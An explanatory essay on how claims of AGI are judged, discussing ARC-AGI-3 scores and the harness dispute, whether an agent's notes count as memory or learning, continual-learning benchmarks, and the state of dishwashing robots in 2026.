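If a person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI scores 25 percent. If it needs 200, it scores 1 percent, so trying everything until something works earns little. Later levels count for more. Only actions that change the game are counted, so a model can think for any length of time without losing points.

An AI's score depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. In its September comparison, ARC Prize instead used the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, an AI that took 30 would score 44 percent against the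 second-best player and 100 percent against the median.

This helps explain why claims about how well people do differ so much. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which doesn't mean each person can solve them all. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90 percent, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but it worked from the official game logs. An ordinary player would also lose many points when compared with the second-best of ten.

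### From under 1 percent to the first near-perfect score

The best models of March scored almost nothing. These are some later results under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% |
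| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% |

The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report on the foundation's annual results.

But GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which differ mostly because of what information the model could retain as it played.

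The dispute began with the low scores. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring patterns of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI examined the runs of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and blamed the harness for much of the confusion.

OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act, but the harness discarded that reasoning after every action in a game. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. For example, it might work out on move 30 that a switch opens a door only after a patrol has passed, fail to note this down, and have to rediscover it on move 31. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

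OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old moves, it used compaction, which condenses a long record into a shorter one. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced about a sixth as much text.

By September, ARC Prize was testing models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Some were very brief, such as one that recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a company has built for its own model, which for Astra meant keeping its private reasoning and compacting long records.

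Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7 percent, at maximum reasoning effort and a cost of about $26,000. In the adapter, it scored 99.9 percent at a lower effort setting for about $19,000, and still scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none".

Chollet accepts that a company may use general settings that it offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test. He objects to a harness that was built to solve the test or that contains knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Researchers working with Duke University had already tested such a harness, made by hand for one game and containing their understanding of it. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

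Astra's adapter did not contain solutions, so 99.9 percent is a fair result for the agent as OpenAI sells it. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without explaining that the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

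### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

In the adapter, with maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model had effectively reached human parity on the test.

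He was talking only about the test. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its caveat in September was not new. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Work for a shop owner is less predictable, because she may change her mind about what she wants or a supplier may send the wrong file. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

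Another reason for caution is that the score counts the actions a system takes within a game but not its practice beforehand, which Chollet's formula includes. ARC Prize can keep particular games secret, but it published the format in March, so a company could train its models on thousands of similar games. A model with that much practice might need very few actions in a new game without being an especially efficient learner.

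There is some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, the leader in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less in Witness than in ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The test also doesn't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

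People have practice too. Most of the human players had probably used a computer and played games before, and they had lived for years in a world of objects. It is therefore hard to say whose experience was greater, but a difference remains, because very few people have played thousands of games without instructions.

Later results leave the question open. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* dates GPT-6.2 Astra's release to November 17. Faisal reports that it was the first model to score 100 percent with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one, so the gap is not limited to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

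ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI while replacing each test that AI passes. This may look like moving the goalposts, and *ARC-AGI-3* openly describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target, but "any skill a human can" covers far more than one kind of game. However, the foundation has no point at which it would say that the definition has been met. As long as people can think of new skills to test, a company could pass every test so far and still not know whether its AI counts as AGI.

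### What was new in the shop's folder

Exploring the folder resembles playing one of these games. The agent starts without the information it needs, chooses where to look and has to revise its guesses. The resemblance is even closer when a model can use tools to play. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For tu93, it wrote one to find a way through the maze, then others for combat and patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened. The file-exploring agent similarly wrote a program to add up September's refunds.

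The folder was much less mysterious than a game, though. The owner told the agent what was wrong, and the harness supplied a description of each tool. The shop's figures, the layout of its programs, how its tills recorded refunds and the cause of the gap were new to the agent. But its model had very probably learned the conventions in training, including how README files are used, the usual trouble with capital letters, how to read the programming language, why a refund should reduce sales, and how a program that checks totals can confirm a repair.

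Without this knowledge, the job would have been far harder. An agent that did not know what a refund was could have read every file without noticing anything wrong. In Chollet's terms, this agent had a lot of prior knowledge and the difficulty of generalizing was low. It deserves credit for combining what it knew with what it found, but the repair is weak evidence that it could have learned an unfamiliar system.

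A fairer test would take away the conventions and leave the fault. Testers could do this in five steps:

1. Invent a small programming language and supply a program that runs it, so that the agent can find out what each command does by experiment.
2. Invent a way of storing records. For example, each file might contain only corrections to the one before it, with the amounts written in base 7 and the order of the files given by their last lines. The file names would be meaningless.
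3. Put the same kind of fault into an ordinary folder and an invented one.
4. Give both folders to the agent and to working programmers, with the same tools. Different programmers should get each folder, and the agent should start each one without notes from the other.
5. Count how many times each of them lists, reads, searches, edits or runs something before the totals are right.

Suppose the median programmer needs 40 actions in the ordinary folder and 100 in the invented one, while the agent needs 10 and 90. The agent would be four times as efficient as the programmer in the ordinary folder but only slightly more efficient in the invented one, so most of its lead must have come from knowing the conventions. If it needed only 25 actions in the invented folder, it would be four times as efficient there too, and a judge should be much more impressed.

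Testers could then add a second and a third folder that follow the same invented rules. An agent that understood the first folder should need fewer actions in the later ones, if it can still see its earlier work or its notes. The testers would need new rules for each round of testing so that developers couldn't train agents on them.

Companies often have homemade systems that only one employee, now retired, ever understood, so this kind of test is less artificial than it may seem. An agent that could learn those systems would be more useful than one that could repair only conventional folders.

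### General over which tasks?

The two kinds of folder show that an agent may be general over one set of tasks and not over another. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is true of every claim of AGI. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent and the other letters stand for choices that the speaker has to make:

- T is the family of tasks that count.
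- μ is the distribution of those tasks, or how often each kind comes up.
- Π is the measure of performance.
- B is the budget, including computing, memory, time, practice and the use of tools.

Majumdar says that without all four, a claim of AGI is undefined rather than false. Astra's two scores are a good example, because the harnesses let it use its memory in different ways.

The distribution is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose an agent repairs 98 percent of ordinary folders and 20 percent of invented ones, and the pass mark is 90 percent. If 95 percent of the folders are ordinary, it succeeds about 94 percent of the time and passes the test. If half are ordinary, the same agent succeeds 59 percent of the time and fails the test.

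Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can take away an agent's status as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If testers replace 1 percent of the tasks, the success rate can change by at most one percentage point, so only an agent close to the pass mark could lose its status. But if they change every task very slightly, the success rate could collapse. For example, the shop's loading program worked perfectly in July and August, but in September one capital letter made it get every refund wrong.

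He also concludes that no computer program could correctly classify every agent as AGI or not AGI, for reasons related to Turing's result about programs that may never finish. Testers can still sample tasks and estimate how often an agent succeeds, as they do now.

### Whether people are general either

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" because, they argue, human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. People are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and don't notice the rest. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best chess player in history, but he loses to an ordinary computer program. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

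According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit after 0, 1, 0, 1, and all possible sequences are equally likely. The next digit is then as likely to be 1 as 0, so spotting the pattern that would lead most people to guess 0 doesn't help. A method can do better only if it makes correct assumptions about the problems it is used on.

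The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything. It is a weaker objection to ordinary definitions of AGI, because the problems people care about are not a random selection from all possible problems. For example, shops subtract refunds every month, and a program that expects them to continue will usually be right. Legg and Hutter also avoid the theorem's assumption by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

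Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said an earlier version of LeCun's argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

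Their argument is stronger than Hassabis's. With unlimited time and memory, even a very simple computer can in principle run any program, so his standard would make it as general as a brain. A better reply is that "general" has never had to mean "unlimited". A general store doesn't sell everything, but it sells a wider range of things than a shoe shop. People can learn to cook, drive, do accounts and comfort a friend, while a chess program can only play chess. "General" is a useful word for that difference, even if people and chess programs are both hopeless at most imaginable problems.

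Goldfeder and colleagues say that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of people as general may aim only to imitate them. They instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

Measuring how fast an agent learns has an advantage over testing it on an endless list of skills. But a tester still has to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Majumdar's objection therefore applies to their definition too. The comparison with people also depends on whether the tester counts actions, money or training. Astra learned the games in about half as many actions as people, but ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13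 per game before bonuses, and they didn't need years of training on text.

The proposal is also closer to LeCun's own research than a neutral definition would be. Goldfeder and colleagues say it points toward world models, which predict how a situation will change. They doubt systems that produce text one piece at a time, because small errors build up over a long task. Astra's results make that doubt less convincing. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact symbolic models of the games in its notes, including one from the 708th frame of a game.

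By this definition, the file-exploring agent would have to be able to learn to wash a dish, since humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize a definition by Hassabis for seeming to leave out physical tasks, but they also insist that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. These positions are consistent if the intelligence can consist of several specialists coordinated by software, which they allow. A company could then add a robot to the file-exploring agent and let the robot learn to wash dishes.

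## Deciding whether notes, files and tools count as part of the system

A company that adds a robot, a search tool or a folder for notes to its agent changes the product it is selling. A judge therefore has to decide what counts as part of the system before asking whether it is AGI. The system could be the model alone, the model plus a standard harness that every competitor gets, or the finished product, and the verdict on the file-exploring agent depends on which one the judge chooses.

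| What the judge tests | What it can do about the sales report | What it keeps for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Suggest likely causes, if the owner pastes in the files | Nothing |
| The model in a standard harness | Find the fault, repair it and run the check | Whatever the rules of the test let it save |
| The finished product | The same, perhaps with the company's own instructions for common tills | Its notes, and anything else the company's memory software saves |

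The model alone can't open a file, so it fails any definition based on finished work, though it might do well on written tests of knowledge or mathematics. A standard harness makes models easier to compare but can hold them back, as it did with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The shop owner would pay for the finished product.

Judging the product means also judging work done by people. During 2026 OpenAI's staff wrote "skills", instructions that show its models how to do things the company's way. Brockman told Stratechery that some of these now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better approaches than the ones people wrote down. If a product came with a staff-written guide to how tills record refunds, the staff would deserve part of the credit for repairing the sales report.

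Ordinary tools cause less difficulty. A bookkeeper isn't considered less capable for using a calculator, and Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. A tool is suspect mainly when it contains the answer, like a button that finds refund errors. On this view, a robot arm would be treated like any other tool.

Memory is hard to classify because several definitions require the system itself to learn. If the harness shows the model its note about the capital letter in December, the agent may have learned something or may only have left itself a message.

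### Thompson's question and Brockman's reply

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, raised this with Brockman in their September interview. Thompson thinks agents became so useful because they could write things down, which let them remember. He asked whether that was the end state, or whether AGI would need a language model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that the important thing is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He called it one of the "details" whether its memory is in the weights. He said that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected agents to need extremely long context windows, but that a scratchpad and a shorter window had turned out to go "unreasonably far."

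A few days later Thompson gave his own answer in Stratechery. He defines AGI as "AI that learns continuously", so Astra doesn't qualify, because its weights don't change in use. His example is a home server he was planning with Claude Fable 5. The model's training data ended in January, when computer memory was expensive but much cheaper than in August. Claude kept making recommendations that ignored the new prices and urging him to wait for prices to fall. Thompson also considered the argument that AGI arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, a harness in which the model wrote itself many notes, but he decided that this note-taking only simulated continuous learning and didn't count.

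A web search or a one-line note could have supplied the August price, so the mistake about prices in his example doesn't show that the weights have to change. The advice to wait is better evidence that they do, because a buyer who had watched prices climb since January might well have stopped expecting them to fall, without writing that down as a rule.

Reece (2026), a software developer, replied the same day that he agreed with Thompson's definition but found the memory of current agents "almost indistinguishable from learning." His agent's memory folder holds 7 megabytes of small text files. At about six characters a word, that is more than a million words, probably too many for the model to take in at once, so what the agent can use depends on whether it opens the right file. Reece was impressed by how much his agent knows but didn't report whether it had become better at any kind of work.

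### Aids that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover for serious weaknesses and make a system look more general than it is. A long context window is one example. Developers load a whole codebase into it because the model can't store what it learned yesterday. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

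Another example is software that searches for documents before the model answers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no up-to-date memory of its own experience.

They suggest that a proper long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the main network. But developers usually save an adapter as a separate file and load it alongside the model, much as a harness loads a note, so notes can't be disqualified just for being outside the original network. The difference is that an adapter changes the calculation behind every word the model produces, whereas the model has to read a note and then apply it.

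Some of their sample questions don't separate notes from memory either. Testers might ask the system to recall a grocery list, or to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. An agent with well-organized notes could do both. But the system is also supposed to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time." This is harder with notes, because the agent has to realize that a note is relevant before searching for it.

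*Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes a test for this problem. Testers mention a preference during a series of sessions, then check separately whether the agent knows the preference and whether it acts on it. The shop's agent might correctly answer that the owner wants whole dollars and still send her a report that includes cents.

The warning about contortions is fair, but people rely on aids too, and few bookkeepers could do their work without paper. An aid undermines a claim of generality if it works only on the kind of case its designers had in mind. Testers can check this by trying other kinds of cases.

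### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar question about people in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. To get to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address, on 53rd Street, in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Brockman reasoned the same way in his reply to Thompson, although he was talking about products rather than minds.

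Clark and Chalmers argue that four features of Otto's notebook make it part of his mind. They don't claim the same of every book people own. An agent's notes have some of these features more clearly than others.

**Otto always has his notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.** Whether an agent does the same with its notes depends on the harness. If the harness puts the notes into the context window at the start of every job, the agent meets this condition. If the model has to choose to open them, it may begin work without reading the notes.

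**He can get at the information easily.** An agent with 20 notes can do this, but in a folder the size of Reece's, a search for "refund" will miss a note that uses "return" instead.

**He trusts what he finds.** Agents often meet this condition, but they trust their notes too much, as the experiments below show. An agent that checked each note against the current files would keep better records but resemble Otto less.

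**The information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier.** Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. If it is, and "consciously" is essential, an agent's notes count only if the agent is conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. A more useful, looser version requires that the agent wrote the note itself, based on its own work. The note about the capital letter meets this version, because the agent wrote it after the totals matched. The shop's README and the skills written by OpenAI's staff don't. A judge can use this version to separate what the agent learned from what people told it.

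The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one. A pencil helps a mathematician do a sum, but it doesn't do arithmetic. They add that human memory works differently from a notebook. For example, if Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably also drop her plan to take the usual train. But if Otto corrects the address in his notebook, the directions three pages later stay the same until he notices and changes them.

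*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found that different readers could reuse a memory that an agent had organized. If the shop owner can give the folder of notes to a rival company's agent, it seems more natural to call the folder part of the system she bought than part of the first agent's mind.

Most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, so a judge can apply them without deciding what belongs to a mind. Under those definitions, notes that the agent wrote and can use should count. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ask whether a system has each of the abilities that people have. By that standard, notes don't make up for a missing memory ability, just as Otto still has a memory disorder even though he reliably gets to the museum with his notebook.

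### Agents with and without their past experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much past experience helps a system. Each system works through a series of related problems twice, once with its earlier experience available and once starting from scratch on each problem. The problems cover six areas, including forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

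One of their tasks is much like exploring the shop's folder. The agent must answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

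The gain from experience is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from scratch and 55 with experience gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. These are some of the results, averaged over the six areas:

| Model | What it keeps from earlier problems | Gain | Cost of a run |
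|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full record | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One long conversation, which Claude Code condenses as it grows | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A notepad that the model updates | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories that a program called Mem0 extracts, with the ten most relevant shown each time | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | The full record | 20.1% | $18.40 |
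| GPT-5.4 | A "playbook" that a system called ACE updates after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | A notepad that the model updates | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Experience helped in every case, but both models gained less from a notepad than from the full record, probably because their notes left out things they needed later. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory software, which is slightly too broad because Mem0 did as well as the full record with GPT-5.4. The full record also has to fit in the context window. It fit here because each series had only tens of problems, but the record of a year's work for a shop would be far longer.

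The systems often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Memory software drew general rules from coincidences and kept outdated beliefs. The shop's agent could also keep an outdated belief if it saved a note that refund labels have a capital letter and the till supplier later changed them back.

The gains also varied widely by area. The best system learned a lot about sales but almost nothing from poker, the codebase or a series of disease studies. In the database task, the gap was largely because the system often scored zero when it started from scratch, rather than because it kept improving with experience. The newest model tested came out in April 2026, so current models may do better.

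Correct notes can also do harm when an agent uses them on the wrong kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had agents repair code over 12 rounds in which the same families of task kept returning. The agents saved a lesson only after checking it with tests that ran the code, but a lesson from one family could still hurt their work on another. Over 27 series of tasks in random order, sorting the lessons by family raised the average score by 0.063 compared with one shared memory, and by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory. These figures imply that the shared memory scored 0.008 lower than a memory that was never updated. That difference is too small to mean much, but 12 rounds of lessons should have raised the score.

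The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one professional role, and the later ones draw on what the agent picked up earlier, such as a user's preferences or the right way to use a tool. It describes learning as a change in two things:

(θ, s) → (θ′, s′)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is everything the harness saves. The testers kept the weights fixed, so only s could change. The exam's definition of learning includes changes to s, so Brockman's position is built into that definition. The testers also note that people still set most of the rules for what agents save and when, although agents are beginning to make some of these choices.

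The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 286 of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in only 28 tasks, even though it got feedback and a second attempt whenever it failed. These low scores don't prove that its memory was poor, because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and failing the first one loses all five. The testers compared runs with and without feedback but didn't make the same comparison for memory, so Opus 5 might have done nearly as well with an empty folder.

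### What a note can carry

Notes preserve facts well. The agent needs only one line to record that the tills enter refunds as positive amounts. Many procedures are nearly as easy to record, such as running the check after every change to a program. But an agent could find every fact in its folder and still not get better at anything. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) treats finding the right information and learning new skills during use as separate abilities.

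Practised skill is harder to write down. A bookkeeper who has seen 10,000 invoices may notice that one looks wrong before she can explain why. She could list some of the signs, but probably not all of them.

People can get better at a task through practice without remembering the practice. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of events. She had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although he never remembered having done it before. The file-exploring agent has the opposite limitation. It can keep a perfect record of every session, but no session changes its weights.

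The gap between notes and practice may be smaller than this suggests, because notes can contain examples as well as rules. Language models can learn a new task from examples in the context window while their weights stay fixed. A folder with 200 marked invoices might therefore give the agent something like the bookkeeper's skill, as long as the harness keeps the examples in the context window. The full record may have worked better than the notepad for Asawa and colleagues because a summary leaves out most of the examples. However, they didn't test any system that updates its weights, so nobody can tell from their results how much more the agents would have learned that way.

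### A test with notebooks on both sides

Testers could get closer to an answer by teaching the agent and people a new skill, letting both keep notes, and then testing both on new cases. For example, the skill could be deciding claims, written as short letters, for an invented insurance company. Some decisions would follow a rule that fits in one sentence. Others would depend on a mixture of details that learners could pick up only by deciding many claims and finding out which decisions were right.

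1. Everyone decides 50 claims before any teaching, to establish a starting score.
2. Over five daily sessions, everyone decides 40 claims a day and gets feedback on each. The harness clears the agent's context window between sessions and leaves only its folder. The folder and the notebooks have the same limit of 3,000 words, so that the agent can't just save every letter.
3. In the fourth session the testers change one rule without announcing it, to see who goes on following old notes.
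4. A week later everyone decides 50 new claims with their notes. The people then decide another 50 without them.
5. People who had no lessons get the best of the notebooks and decide the same new claims.

The untaught group shows whether the skill needs practice. If they did as well as the people who took the lessons, everything important about the skill could be written in a notebook, and the testers would have to invent a harder one. The testers should also repeat the test with the letters in a different order, because a lucky early example could make a learner look quick.

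Suppose everyone starts at 50 percent. After the lessons, people score 90 percent with their notebooks and 80 percent without them, while the agent scores 75 percent with its folder. Without the folder, the agent would score about 50 percent again because its weights are the same, so there is no need to test it that way. The untaught group scores 65 percent.

With these results, the agent would have learned more than a stranger could get from a good set of notes, but less than people learned from the same lessons. Brockman could say that the agent had learned a new skill, and Thompson could say that the model had learned nothing. The shop's owner would care mainly about the 75 percent, since she has no reason to take the folder away.

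## Deciding whether washing dishes belongs in the test

If a robot arm counts as a tool, as a calculator does, a company could connect an arm to the file-exploring agent and tell it to wash dishes. The agent would still need embodied competence, or skill at physical tasks in ordinary surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether such skill is part of general intelligence, and their arguments are easier to judge if you know what washing a dish involves and how well the best robots do it.

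### Washing up in a strange kitchen

Suppose a robot has to wash a greasy pan and a wine glass by hand in a kitchen that is new to it.

1. It finds the sponge, the soap and the dishes. The glass is especially hard to locate because light passes through it, and a depth sensor may measure the distance to whatever is behind it.
2. It lifts the glass out of the pile in the sink without knocking anything over, and may have to pass it from one hand to the other to turn it the right way up.
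3. It holds the glass firmly enough to stop it slipping but not so firmly that it breaks.
4. It scrubs. One hand presses the sponge against a curved surface while the other pushes back just hard enough to keep the pan still.
5. It decides whether the pan is clean. A thin film of grease hardly shows on wet metal, so people often run a finger over it.
6. If the glass starts to slip, the robot tightens its grip or catches it.

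The third step is harder than it sounds. For a gripper with two fingers pressing from opposite sides, the smallest force that will hold an object up is:

F = m × g / (2 × μ)

Here F is the force from each finger, m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, which is lower for slippery surfaces. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5, and about 15 newtons if soap lowers μ to 0.1. The robot can't see μ, so it has to detect the glass starting to slip or have learned from practice how soapy glasses behave.

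Most of the robots in the news load a dishwasher rather than scrub dishes by hand, so a judge should check which of these a robot that "does the dishes" can do. Loading is still difficult. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the humanoid robot maker Figure, lists challenges that include cluttered stacks, slippery and fragile items, and racks that allow only centimeters of error.

### The kitchen compared with the folder

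Searching a stranger's cupboards is a lot like exploring an unfamiliar folder. In both, the agent starts without knowing where things are, tries likely places and uses what it finds. The tasks differ mostly when the agent has to change something.

| | Repairing the sales report | Washing up |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Exact text after every step, and a program that checks the totals | Camera images that the robot's own hands may block, and grease that hardly shows |
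| Undoing a mistake | Restore the old version of the file | Impossible once a glass has broken |
| Precision | One wrong character can spoil the result | A plate can stand a little crooked, but the grip has to be right |
| Time to react | The folder waits | A falling glass doesn't |
| Training data | Huge amounts of text and code | Very little, and expensive to collect |

Precision is the one respect in which washing dishes can be more forgiving than working with files. A bowl can usually sit two centimeters to the left without causing a problem, whereas a capital letter put the shop's accounts out by $2,300.

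Reversibility matters because it determines whether an agent can make up for failures by trying again. If a robot handles each dish correctly 90 percent of the time, a second try could raise its success rate to 99 percent, but only if the first failure did no damage. The robot can try again if it fails to pick up a plate, but not if it drops the plate and breaks it.

The model also has no time limit for each request when it works in the folder. A glass falling from a 90-centimeter counter reaches the floor in a little over 0.4 seconds. In *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (2026), a research robot that moves dishes from a sink to a dishwasher takes about two seconds on average to plan a movement. A robot therefore needs a much faster kind of control to catch a slipping glass than it uses to plan the job.

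### Moravec's paradox and its critics

In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* notes that a computer can easily beat the best chess players, but building a robot that can pick one chess piece out of a cluttered pile would be a feat of engineering.

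The usual explanation is evolution. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, points out that our ancestors faced physical challenges every day and rarely had to do calculus. People are therefore so good at handling objects that they don't notice the difficulty, and they can't explain how they do it. This means programmers can't write rules for the skill, and a language model can't learn it by reading, since hardly anyone posts instructions for how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan.

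But Physical Intelligence argues that the paradox comes from a shortage of data. On this view, washing a pan isn't fundamentally harder than mathematics. The web is full of worked mathematics but has almost no records of the forces in a person's wrist, so a company that collected enough of those records could train a model on them. Physical Intelligence sells this approach, so it has an obvious reason to favor the explanation. It also has some evidence, because its robots did several tasks that experts had chosen for their difficulty, most with under nine hours of new data each.

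Benjie Holson, the roboticist who chose those tasks, was surprised too. He had proposed them as "Robot Olympics" events that he thought would force companies to go beyond robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. He also learned that Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensing, although gripping and scrubbing seem to depend on it. Experts are apparently not very reliable judges of which physical tasks are hard for a machine.

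The paradox also divides tasks in the wrong place if it separates everything mental from everything physical. Speakers at a conference warned that robots that can do a backflip may still struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water (reported in Fortune, 2025). A backflip is as physical as fetching water, but it is easier for a robot because it takes place on a known floor and involves no other object. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, found robots already doing commercial work in warehouses, on delivery routes and underwater. They note that a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

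Examples such as chess and coffee cups also can't show how often the pattern holds, because people remember them for their striking contrast. People don't bring up tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, such as putting ten names in alphabetical order, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's stock prices.

A lack of training data is an awkward excuse for the agent. If it can't wash a dish only because developers had no dishwashing data to train it on, then its range of abilities follows its training data rather closely. The folder with invented conventions was meant to test for the same limitation.

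### What robots could do by late 2026

Rivière and Denain provide the best outside assessment, although they reviewed footage, company reports and interviews and did not test the robots themselves. They defined cleaning a kitchen as loading the dishwasher and starting it, cleaning other items and putting them away, and removing visible debris from the surfaces. In February 2026 no robot could do all of this. They rated the task "Significant limits in lab", the second lowest of five categories, but thought dishwasher loading and counter cleaning were each getting close to the next category up.

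Figure gave the most complete dishwasher demonstration in the review. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, stacks the dishes in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. This takes four minutes and 61 actions, and Figure says nobody intervened. When its hands are full, it uses other parts of its body, shutting a drawer with a hip and raising the dishwasher door with a foot.

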